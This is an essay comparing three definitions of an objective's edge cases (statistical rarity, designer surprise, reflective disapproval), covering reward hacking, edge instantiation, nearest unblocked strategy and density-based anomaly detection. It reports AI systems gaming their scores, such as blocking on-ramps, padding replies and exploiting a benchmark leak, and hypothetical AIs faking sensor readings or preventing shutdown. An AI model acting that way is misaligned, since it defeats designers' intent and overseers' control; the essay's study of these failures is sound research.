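# Three definitions of an edge case of an objective: statistical rarity, designer surprise and reflective disapproval

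## Why maximising an objective leads to its extreme cases

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of options for one that scores high on some measure. Route planners are optimisers, and so is the training process behind a modern AI system, which adjusts the system in small steps towards behaviour that earns more reward. The objective, or proxy, U, is the score that designers give the optimiser, and the intended value, V, is what they wanted from it. The two rarely match, because people can measure and write down only part of what they care about. For example, a video site can count clicks far more easily than it can tell whether its viewers spent the evening well.

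The mismatch may do no harm while the search is weak. A stronger search reaches more options, some of which have a high U and a low V. Researchers call the result reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the score rewards the wrong thing. In the other, the score is reasonable, but a bug in the environment lets the system collect it without doing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally defines a pair of U and V as hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that U and V rank in opposite orders. A proxy has to meet demanding standards to be unhackable by this definition. Still, the existence of a bad option does not explain why an optimiser should end up at it.

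### Unconstrained variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an often-quoted explanation in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only k of an outcome's n variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

Maximising an objective leads to its extreme cases because the things people value compete for resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people value, a limit on how much of them the world can hold at once, and an objective that omits some of them. They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise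 an attribute that the objective counts. The objective would then increase, so the earlier state could not have been the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, V is highest when each attribute is 5, which gives a V of 20. An optimiser whose U counts only revenue and engagement sets each of those to about 7.07 and the other two to 0. This raises U from 10 to 14.1 but lowers V from 20 to 14.1. When they run the optimisation step by step, V rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes they include in U. The loss in V is larger when attributes are allowed to fall lower. If the feasible states above any given level of V form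 a closed and bounded set, lowering the floor on a single omitted attribute far enough can make V arbitrarily low.

Russell says only that this happens "often". *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, connects the remark to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. When the objective and constraints are all linear and a maximum exists, some corner of the feasible region attains it. Outside that setting, going to extremes is only a tendency. A variable that doesn't trade off against anything U counts, such as the colour of the server-room door, can stay unchanged. An extreme value also need not be bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede about their own theorem.

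### Smiles

In 2001, for example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then using that recognition as the built-in reward for far more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

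If U is the number of smiles, and each smile uses an amount m of a stock of matter M, then U is M/m, and halving the matter in each smile doubles the score. U has no term for the size of a smile or for whether a happy person is smiling, so the search doesn't stop at human faces, and the smile shrinks until physics allows nothing smaller. Alignment researchers call this edge instantiation, meaning that the highest-scoring instance of a concept lies at an edge of the space of options, where people would call it a freakish example or no example at all. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives more everyday examples, such as a sandwich that is tiny, huge or toxic, and predicts that such cases will become more common as AI systems search wider spaces than people can.

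Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found the smiley-face scenario self-contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He was right that such a machine could tell them apart, but the dispute is over which of them its objective would score as a smile. Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* (Read the Sequences) that telling two images apart is easy, while deciding which of them belongs in a category depends on what people want the category for. A training set might have three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them would both fit every label, so a machine could see the difference and still have learned the wrong rule. Even a flawless detector of human smiles would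 not be enough, because a sufficiently powerful machine could wire real faces into a permanent smile.

### Pass/fail goals

An obvious fix is to stop asking for as much as possible. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program whose objective is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The program predicts the expected score of each available action and outputs one that scores high. Extra water doesn't raise the score. The objective omits much that Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, but the omission looks harmless for such a modest task.

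A broom that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise can still flood the room, because it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Its expected score is the probability of success. Suppose four buckets give a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron, and pouring all night raises this to 99.99% by allowing for a leak or for "full" meaning slightly above the brim. Pouring all night then has the higher expected score, even though it floods the room. In a similar example from MIRI, a sandwich-making robot might raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.9999% by making sure that nobody can switch it off.

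Aiming for a middling number runs into similar trouble. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from a doubt about Russell's remark. An AI that maximises widget production gains from dominating the world's widget industry. One with a target of 15 widgets seems to gain nothing from that, if an efficient factory already makes 15. But give it the objective −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, and the expected score splits in two:

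E[−(w − 15)²] = −Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

Ordinary production is enough to minimise the second term. The first term is the variance of w, which comes from breakdowns and late deliveries. It keeps falling with every further bit of control over suppliers and anyone else who might interfere, so aiming for an ordinary value of w also means pushing its variance to an extreme.

The gain can be tiny, only 0.0009 in the broom's case. A larger penalty on extra effort would stop the broom at four buckets, so the argument applies only where U puts little or no penalty on effort. A designer could also have the system accept any plan that meets a threshold instead of searching for the best one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) describes a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to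 make as many as physically possible, and that plan would pass, because the threshold allows ordinary plans but does not favour them over extreme ones.

### Banning one solution at a time

If a search keeps returning a bad solution, forbidding that solution tends to fail. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, explains why. Let X be the outcome with the highest U, and let P be a penalty meant to cover X. The new maximum is often X′, the outcome closest to X that P does not cover, because X′ keeps most of what made X score well.

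The entry describes an AI whose objective is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every controlled drug, it plans to research a new one. They then forbid it to drug anyone by force, so it plans to use a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After they block that too, the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to alter brains to produce their own opiates.

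This is expected only under three conditions. First, the search must select options by their consequences, so that a substitute with the same consequences earns the same score. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list the neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is final because the designer can check all nine squares. Third, the designers must lack an exact test for what they want, such as checkmate in chess.

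Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that any design of the form "maximise this, minus an ad hoc penalty" looks doomed, and that reasonable people would mostly be exploring other designs. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about the same problem, was less worried and argued that the engineers who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write a semi-general patch. That may be true, but a patch that covers more than the last bad case requires some description of what the bad cases have in common.

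### What makes a high-scoring outcome an exploit

The natural description of an exploit, "high U, low V", doesn't help the designers, because if they could write V down, they would make it the objective and need no penalty. They must instead use a property that they can estimate without having V. Here, an exploit is an outcome that has this property and scores high enough on U to compete with the solutions the designers had in mind. The three definitions in common use differ on what the property is.

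- Statistical rarity: an exploit is a high-scoring outcome with a low probability under a base distribution p, the body of behaviour, such as human demonstrations or an earlier model's outputs, that sets the standard of what is normal.
- Designer surprise: an exploit is a high-scoring outcome with a low probability under the designers' forecast q, the probabilities they give, before the run, to what the optimised system will do.
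- Reflective disapproval: an exploit is a high-scoring outcome that specified people would reject if they knew the facts about it and had time to consider it.

The rarity definition is close to the idea behind Taylor and colleagues' "conservative concepts", which exclude highly atypical examples. Defining edge cases by surprise is closer to the older notion of an unforeseen maximum, a top-scoring option that nobody thought of in advance.

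All three definitions need the words "high-scoring", because most rare, unexpected or unwelcome outcomes are plain failures. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there. Human demonstrations contain almost nothing like that, and nobody would approve of it on reflection, yet no optimiser would select it. U already ranks it low, so penalising it would not change the maximum. In their formal model, random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. A coding agent on an energy grid, for example, would need skill to get even one change accepted, let alone to do serious damage. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the reward hacks in earlier literature are benign, and that designers can typically fix the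 objective afterwards.

The choice of definition matters in practice because nobody can train or program an aversion to "edge cases" as such. Training needs a label or a number for each outcome, and a program needs a function that computes one. To measure rarity, designers need a dataset and an estimate of how probable each outcome is within it. To measure surprise, they have to commit to a forecast before the run, and to measure disapproval, they need people to ask or a judge that stands in for them. An aversion to the wrong property can also make a system much less useful. Taylor and colleagues say that one of the main attractions of learning systems is that they find clever solutions their programmers would not have thought of, and a penalty on rare or unexpected outcomes discourages those solutions as well as the molecular smiley face.

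## The first definition: outcomes that are rare in a body of data

In the simplest version of the rarity definition, an outcome x is rare if p(x) ≤ t, where p is a base distribution and t is a small threshold. Designers can choose t by deciding what share of ordinary behaviour they are willing to treat as rare. If that share is 5%, the outcomes above the threshold together hold 95% of the probability.

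When the outcomes form a list, such as the legal moves in a board game, p(x) is an ordinary probability. When they vary continuously, as the position of a robot arm does, any exact outcome has probability zero, so p(x) has to be a density. A density is the probability per unit of length, area or volume around x.

### Density and the typical set

When there are many variables, the outcomes with the highest probability density can be ones that almost never occur. For example, suppose 100 independent variables are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a random draw from the centre, where every variable is 0, is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 100, and the distance is about 10. Some 95% of draws land between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre. But the density at a point r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it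 is highest at the centre, where it is about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as at distance 10. The chance of a draw landing within 5 of the centre is about 1 in 10¹⁵.

The discrepancy arises because a thin shell at distance r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹, which grows faster than the density falls until r reaches √99, or about 9.95. Almost all the probability is therefore in a shell around that distance, where the density is unremarkable.

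The typical set, a notion from information theory, is built to match that shell. Let H be the entropy of p, which is the average of −log p(x) over draws from p. An outcome is in the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε, and on this version of the definition an outcome is rare if it falls outside the set. For the 100 variables, the left-hand side equals ½|r² − 100|. With ε = 14, about 95% of draws are in the typical set, and the centre, where the left-hand side is 50, is not. A density threshold that also keeps 95% of draws treats everything within about 11.2 of the centre as normal. The two versions thus disagree completely about the centre. Lists of outcomes have the same problem. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which nobody will ever see.

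Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed the typical set because density thresholds were failing on images. One model of clothing pictures gave an all-black image the highest density of any input that researchers tried, although nobody saw the model generate one. Models of CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite figures showing that one such model gave the house number the higher density in about 94% of pairs. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, a 2024 paper, adds that this failure arises only when the foreign data are simpler than the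 training data. Blank or repetitive outputs are simple in this sense, so a density threshold may pass the degenerate outputs that a designer would most like to catch.

Density thresholds still work well on some data. Kim and colleagues tested them on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 variables, and found that the thresholds had the best average score of the 14 methods compared. They attribute the contrast with images to tabular data having fewer variables and weaker correlations between them. A chatbot's reply or a robot's trajectory is more like an image, because it has many strongly related parts.

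The typical-set test also misses some rare outcomes, including ones an optimiser is likely to produce. Suppose one of the 100 variables is 10 and the other 99 are exactly 0. This outcome's distance from the centre is 10, so it belongs to the typical set, and it also clears the density threshold. Yet a draw from p would practically never include a variable ten standard deviations from its mean. Russell's remark about unconstrained variables predicts outcomes much like this one, and neither test would catch them. Checking each variable separately would, but it would miss strange combinations of ordinary values. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, conclude that different notions of typicality can behave very differently and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

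### Describing the same outcomes differently

A deeper objection applies in any number of dimensions, and even to someone who knows p perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that whether something is abnormal should not depend on the coordinates in which someone happens to record it. Density does depend on them. If y = f(x) is a smooth, reversible redescription of a single variable, then

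p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f stretches the scale, because the same probability covers a longer interval, and it rises where f compresses the scale. With several variables, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′.

Suppose cubic crates have sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length s has density 2s, so larger crates are more common. Each crate could be recorded by its side length, the area of one face or its volume. For face area, f(s) = s² and f′(s) = 2s, so the density is 2s/(2s) = 1. For volume, f(s) = s³ and f′(s) = 3s², so the density is 2s/(3s²) = 2/(3s).

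| Recorded quantity | Density | Crate with 0.2 m sides | Crate with 0.8 m sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, s | 2s | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Face area, s² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, s³ | 2/(3s) | 3.33 | 0.83 |

When the records list sides, the probability density at the large crate's size is four times that at the small crate's. When they list volumes, the ratio is reversed, although the workers and the crates are the same. The answer still depends on which measurement is recorded if "rare" means the lowest-density 5%. The rare crates are those with sides below 0.22 metres if the records list sides, but those with sides above 0.97 metres if they list volumes.

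Face area makes all crates equally dense because s² is also the probability that a crate's side is at most s, known as the cumulative distribution function. Replacing any continuous variable with its cumulative probability makes its density uniform. For several variables, Le Lan and Dinh replace the first with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. The outcomes then fill a cube with a density of 1 everywhere. Since −log p(x) and H are both 0, every outcome is also inside the typical set, so nothing is rare on either version of the definition. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, under mild conditions, for any ranking of outcomes from dense to sparse, some redescription produces it.

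Side and volume are both natural ways to describe a crate, and neither was built to fool anyone. The descriptions inside machine learning systems also come from design choices that people made for other reasons. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) give an example from language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies in place of human raters, and used GPT-4 to identify replies that exploited the score. They had designed their own reward model to discard information irrelevant to human preferences. In its internal representation, the exploitative replies lay far from the replies of the chatbot's earlier version, across four language models and fifteen datasets. They did not see this pattern in a standard reward model's representation.

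Designers also cannot simply look for the best description in advance, because a good description depends on the anomalies they want to find, and they have no examples of unknown exploits. In tests on images, Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated foreign pictures from familiar ones, which raised detection scores by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features that suited one set of foreign pictures made detection worse on others.

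A similar objection applies to text. Le Lan and Dinh accept that relabelling the items on a list leaves their probabilities unchanged, but point out that someone still has to decide what counts as one item. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are refusals, spread evenly over 10,000 wordings, and 0.1% are one fixed error message. The error message is 100 times as probable as any single refusal if each wording is a separate outcome, but refusals are 100 times as common as error messages if outcomes are kinds of reply.

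### Comparing two distributions

Comparing two distributions avoids the problem. Let π be the distribution of what the optimised system does. Redescription divides both π(x) and p(x) by |f′(x)|, so their ratio π(x)/p(x) stays the same. Suppose a robot takes over the crate-making, and the side lengths of its crates have density 2(1 − s). For a crate with 0.2-metre sides, the robot's density is 1.6 and the workers' is 0.4, a ratio of 4. By volume, the densities are 13.33 and 3.33, and the ratio is still 4.

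Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, demonstrated the difference in the search for unusual particle collisions. They drew two-dimensional background points from a standard normal distribution and signal points from one with its mean shifted to 1. Two detectors that relied on the background's density found the signal reasonably well at first. They failed when the researchers replaced each coordinate with its cumulative probability, and under another transformation they systematically rejected the signal. A classifier trained to distinguish a mixed sample from pure background, which amounts to estimating a ratio, did equally well in all three coordinate systems. On realistic collision data, changing coordinates had a smaller but not negligible effect.

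A ratio of 4 means that the system produces an outcome four times as often as the base distribution does, but the outcome may be common under both, so the ratio doesn't measure rarity. Computing it also requires a second distribution because, as Li and colleagues note, p(x) alone generally gives no information about the ratio. Designers must guess π before they run the system, and once they have run it, the ratio changes with every round of training. This is why *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) still recommends density-based detectors to physicists who cannot build a comparison sample or who need to judge events one at a time.

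A density threshold also needs a second distribution. As Le Lan and Dinh explain, one can read a density as a ratio whose denominator is a uniform distribution over the chosen coordinates. The employer who records sides is implicitly comparing the crates with a world in which all side lengths are equally likely, while the one who records volumes is assuming a world in which all volumes are equally likely. Divergences such as KL and chi-squared use an explicit ratio, so penalties based on them do not depend on the coordinates.

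### Which data, and what to count

A density or a ratio is useful only once someone has chosen p. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the roads with human drivers. U is the average speed of all vehicles, and V is the negative of the total commuting time. A system that optimises U learns to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

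If p is human driving, this behaviour is extremely rare, since people hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently. If p is the system's own recent training episodes, it is common. If p is the behaviour of an earlier version, its rarity depends on whether that version had already learned to do this.

Each choice of data has a drawback. Human behaviour is independent of the optimiser, but it includes human vices and leaves out whatever only a machine could do. An earlier model's outputs are convenient for chatbots, because the model can compute the probability of any reply, but its recurring faults become part of the standard. Training episodes are plentiful and cover the situations that the system meets, but the optimiser produces them, so an exploit stops being rare if it is repeated often enough. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also defines reward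 hacking relative to a given reference policy, so its definition still depends on the choice of reference.

Designers must also decide whether to count actions or the states that those actions lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this matters with a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, under an objective that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimised controller tends to give slightly less than the base policy at each step, so no single dose looks unusual. But the shortfalls add up, and typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range, in states that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore count how much time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps weighted less.

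Even a count of states can be wrong if it relies on sensor readings. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system whose task is to put food in a room, with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food arrives. The system could print a picture of a sandwich, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. The readings would match those from real food, but their cause has probably never occurred before. This trick counts as rare only if p describes the causes of the observations, which requires the system to have a model of those causes. They suggest describing states by what they imply about later observations, since moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich is paper. They acknowledge that this could fail if the system fed its own sensors from a simulated world, because the later observations would match too.

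### Conservative concepts

Designers often have some examples labelled right or wrong, as well as raw behaviour. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains how to use these examples to exclude untested cases. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are labelled as instances of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 are labelled as non-instances. "All odd numbers" fits every label, but so does "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which admits only nine numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" admits seven and is slightly more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits four but is just a list. A conservative concept is a rule that is still simple but admits as few instances as possible, so the second or third rule would do.

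The choice matters once an optimiser uses the rule. If its objective is to find the largest instance, "all odd numbers" allows it to pick 9⁹⁹⁹ or higher, far from anything in the examples, while either conservative rule limits it to 19.

Arbital's burrito problem applies the idea to a physical task. An AI system has seen five burritos and five other objects, and it must make a new burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups won't refer to poison unless one of the negative examples was poisonous. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples might still leave ricin allowed, as happens when designers ban one bad solution at a time. A conservative rule would instead allow only burritos similar to the five good ones, which contain no poison, so the designers would not have to think of every poison. But it must allow more than those five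 exact arrangements of molecules, or the system could never make a new burrito.

The hard part is deciding how narrow the rule should be. Taylor and colleagues are not sure that a natural middle ground exists between the simplest concept and the smallest one. In the comments on Arbital's entry, readers suggested that a conservative concept is just the output of a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. The reply was that the designers may not know in which ways their examples are ambiguous, so the system has to stay very similar to the positive ones. But similarity, like simplicity, depends on the language used to describe the examples. In a language with a short word for "prime" and none for "odd", the primes would be the simpler choice.

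The same approach extends to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a burrito with nanomachines, because people usually make burritos that way. In another of Arbital's examples, a conservative planner whose goal is to produce smiles might give people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. That is closer to normal than a galaxy of molecular smiley faces, but still a disaster. Arbital also warns that a conservative concept may contain some dangerous instances, and that a strong enough search would find them.

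### Rarity as a criterion and rarity as evidence

People who appeal to rarity may mean that a rare outcome is an edge case by definition. Or they may mean that its rarity is evidence that nobody has checked whether the objective can be trusted for that outcome.

The case for using rarity is that it fits the ordinary meaning of "edge case" and needs no judgement about what is good. Once designers have fixed the data and the description, people with different values can compute the same answer. Rarity also fits many known exploits. Laidlaw and colleagues examined five environments, including the traffic and insulin simulators, and found that the optimised systems usually ended up in states the base policy was very unlikely to reach.

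That finding supports the evidential claim just as well, and Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason for it. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want over the behaviour they have in mind. They express this as a positive correlation between U and V over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A correlation gives little weight to states that seldom occur. Suppose that U and V, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, agree perfectly except in one additional state, where U is 10 and V is −10. If the base policy is in that state one time in a million, the correlation is 0.9998 and the proxy looks excellent. If it is there 1% of the time, the correlation is 0 and the designers would have no reason to use the proxy. A severe conflict between U and V can therefore go unnoticed much more easily in rare states than in common ones.

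The two claims differ about outcomes that are rare but harmless. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples but cannot obtain any of the exact shades of paint used in them, so every screwdriver it can make is unlike anything in the data. If rarity is the criterion, each one is an edge case, even if a thousand customers are happy with the colour. If rarity is only evidence, the new shade is just something that nobody has checked. The system can query a person about the shade, and needs no further checks on it once someone has approved it.

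An old parable that Taylor and colleagues retell has the same structure. A neural network seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks, but it had learned to detect brightness, because every Soviet tank in its training pictures stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. There is nothing wrong with a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, but its absence from the data matters because sorting by tank type and sorting by brightness then fit the pictures equally well. A good system would detect this gap and request clarification about which rule is right.

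Both claims have more trouble with an exploit that is common. Reward models often score longer replies higher even when they are no more helpful, a bias that Miao and colleagues classify as a form of reward hacking. Suppose that p comes from an earlier chatbot that already pads its replies. Padding then can't be an edge case by the rarity criterion, however much it annoys readers. A defender could consistently accept this and say that padding is a different defect with a different remedy, but then a system could avoid every edge case and still routinely exploit its objective.

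The evidential claim also has a problem here, because common outcomes have not necessarily been checked. Human raters may have seen thousands of padded replies and preferred them because they looked thorough. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues rely on involves V, which nobody can measure directly, so designers can believe the correlation is high when it isn't. Their definition of reward hacking has a related limit, because it counts a system as hacking only if its V falls below that of the base policy. A chatbot that behaves exactly like its predecessor, padding included, therefore doesn't count as hacking.

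The evidential claim can still hold if it depends on whether someone who understood an outcome has compared its score with its value, rather than on how often the outcome occurs. In the traffic simulator, rarity is a good guide to which outcomes nobody has checked this way, because the designers chose average speed with ordinary driving in mind. It is a poor guide for padded replies, because the designers would need to know what the raters noticed as well as how many replies they read.

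## The second definition: outcomes the designers did not anticipate

People can only check the outcomes that occur to them. The surprise definition builds on this limit by defining an exploit as a high-scoring outcome that the designers gave a low probability before the run. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives a semi-formal account of how such outcomes arise.

Suppose a programmer is thinking of giving an AI the objective U. The programmer considers a set of options N and finds that option a has the highest expected U among them. Option a also looks good by V, so the programmer concludes that an AI maximising U will choose it and that building such an AI is a great idea. But the AI searches a larger set, M, which contains a and also an option b that the programmer never considered, with

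E[U | b] > E[U | a] and E[V | b] < E[V | a]

The AI therefore prefers b. The programmer may have been right about every option in N. The programmer's mistake was to assume that the best option in N is also the best in M.

Arbital's example comes from a 2009 talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI's objective should be the gain in compression of its sensory data over time, and expected this to motivate science and art, since both involve finding patterns. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts long runs of 1s or 0s with a random key and then reveals the key. Suppose the device shows the AI a million encrypted bits. Without the key they look random, so the AI has to store all of them. Once it has a 256-bit key, it can store just the key and a short note that the original bits were all 1s, which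 saves nearly a million bits. The device can then pick a new key and start again, as often as the hardware allows. A scientific discovery also compresses data, but it may take years and it happens once. Here a is doing art and science, b is building the device, and Schmidhuber's set N did not include b.

Tests can mislead designers in the same way. Arbital calls this a "context disaster" when N is the set of options an AI has during development and M is the set it has after becoming more capable. The AI may behave well throughout testing only because b was not yet available.

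### Three meanings of "not anticipated"

The programmer in Arbital's account never thinks of b. But people also say they did not anticipate an outcome when they thought of it but judged it unlikely, or when they did not intend it.

The measure of surprise applies directly only to outcomes the designers judged unlikely. Their surprise at an outcome x is log(1/q(x)), where q(x) is the probability they gave it. In base 2, surprise is measured in bits, so an outcome given a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit and one given 1/1,000 carries about 10. In an example from *AI Finds A Way*, researchers had considered whether a simulated humanoid could travel with its feet almost always off the ground and decided that it could not, but one then did so by sliding along on its hips.

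If the designers never considered an outcome, they have no q(x) for it. They can add an "anything else" entry to their forecast and give it, say, 5%. Any outcome they did not list then has a probability of at most 5%, so its surprise is at least 4.3 bits. They cannot calculate the exact figure, which could be 5 bits or 50, because they cannot divide the 5% among outcomes they have not thought of.

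Designers may expect an outcome they did not intend. A farmer who leaves eggs and an honesty box by the road, for example, expects some theft but does not intend it. An intended outcome can also be surprising, as when a mathematician sets out to prove a theorem, puts the chance of success at 2%, and succeeds.

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers several reasons why people might never consider b. They may search only for ways of reaching a goal that they would accept themselves, as when someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite. They may skip options that break familiar patterns, such as tiny molecular objects, which solve very few everyday problems. Or they may notice that a raises U without asking whether something else raises it more. The entry concedes that the jar explanation may wrongly imply that people can't search for options they dislike, since chess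 players do look for the moves they least want their opponents to find. It replies that this takes a deliberate change of perspective, which people may neglect when they feel warmly towards the AI they are imagining.

By the entry's own account, these explanations are speculative and rest on a few published proposals and some informal discussions, but they have different consequences for the surprise definition. If people filter out options they would dislike, the options they miss will tend to have a low V, and surprise will be a useful warning sign. If they filter out unusual options, a missed option could just as easily be a breakthrough. People also often resist the missed alternative when someone points it out, according to the entry. By then they have considered it, so if it later happens, they are surprised because they gave it a low probability.

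### Means and results

*Belief in Intelligence* describes a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict the arrival. Someone watching a strong chess program is in a similar position. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, they can say only that the program's next move probably leads to a win, and they would say the same about a time machine that looked ahead and picked a winning move.

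The measured surprise is very different for moves and results. Suppose a novice thinks that ten moves are equally likely at each of the program's 40 turns, and that the program has a 99% chance of winning. Whatever the program plays, its full list of moves carries 40 × log₂10, or about 133 bits of surprise. A win carries 0.01 bits and a loss 6.6. The moves in an ordinary win are therefore about 20 times as surprising as a loss, although only the loss would make anyone suspect a fault.

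A comment on the LessWrong post *expected creative surprises* suggests a correction, which is to subtract the surprise that the forecaster expected to feel:

log(1/q(x)) − H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the forecast. This is the quantity from the typical-set test, with q in place of p and the sign kept. For the list of moves it is zero, because the novice expected 133 bits. For a loss it is still about 6.6 bits. With this correction, a forecaster who is vague about the moves can still detect that something has gone wrong with the result.

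But if the outcome is the score, an exploit doesn't surprise the designers, because they expected a high U and got one. Any surprise has to come from the means. Suppose the friend reaches the airport on time by driving across a playground. The passenger would say that "getting to the airport" included keeping off playgrounds. The designers likewise have to decide which features of the means their forecast covers. They will naturally choose the features they care about, so the forecast already depends on V.

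Designers can limit the problem by forecasting each domain separately. As Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't upset the board. A surprise off the board is therefore much more informative than one on it. This approach works well for a program that can only output moves. But a language model that plays through a computer's command line may also be able to edit the file that records the position, and its designers have to forecast what it will do with every other file too.

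### Known exploits and uninformed designers

An exploit stops being surprising once people have read about it. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI reported that a boat-racing agent had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Anyone who trains the same agent on the same score today should expect this.

The usual answer is to fix the date of the forecast. If the designers write down q before a run, every outcome of that run has a definite surprise, which later publicity doesn't change. But the same behaviour can then count as an edge case in one run and not in an identical later one. *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can work out causes in simulated games, provides an example. Its designers noticed that some models' reports were suspiciously well informed, and found that the interface was leaking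 the name of the hidden scenario. Depending on the model, between 20% and 62% of the final reports repeated the name. The designers did not expect this in their exploratory runs. If they had left the leak in place, they would have expected it in the next run, and the same behaviour would no longer have been an edge case.

Someone who favours the surprise definition might accept this, arguing that designers can fix an exploit they expect. They often can, and the *CausalGame* team did remove the name. But expecting an exploit does not always prevent it. Designers know that reward models tend to favour long replies, for example, yet this knowledge does not by itself stop a chatbot from padding its replies.

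According to *AI Finds A Way*, most experienced designers have also learned to assume that a reward function contains loopholes and to distrust it even after extensive testing. Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that its system will exploit some loophole, and divides that probability evenly among 1,000 candidates. If the system then exploits one of them, the fact that it exploited any loophole carries about 0.15 bits of surprise, while the fact that it exploited that particular one carries about 10 bits. As with the chatbot's refusals, whether the designers anticipated the outcome depends on what counts as one outcome.

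Surprise also depends on what the designer knows, so a badly informed designer has more edge cases. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum optics experiments, and it found one that exceeded the limit Krenn had assumed. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know. A better-read physicist might have been less surprised, though perhaps not by much, because nobody had previously applied the technique to entanglement.

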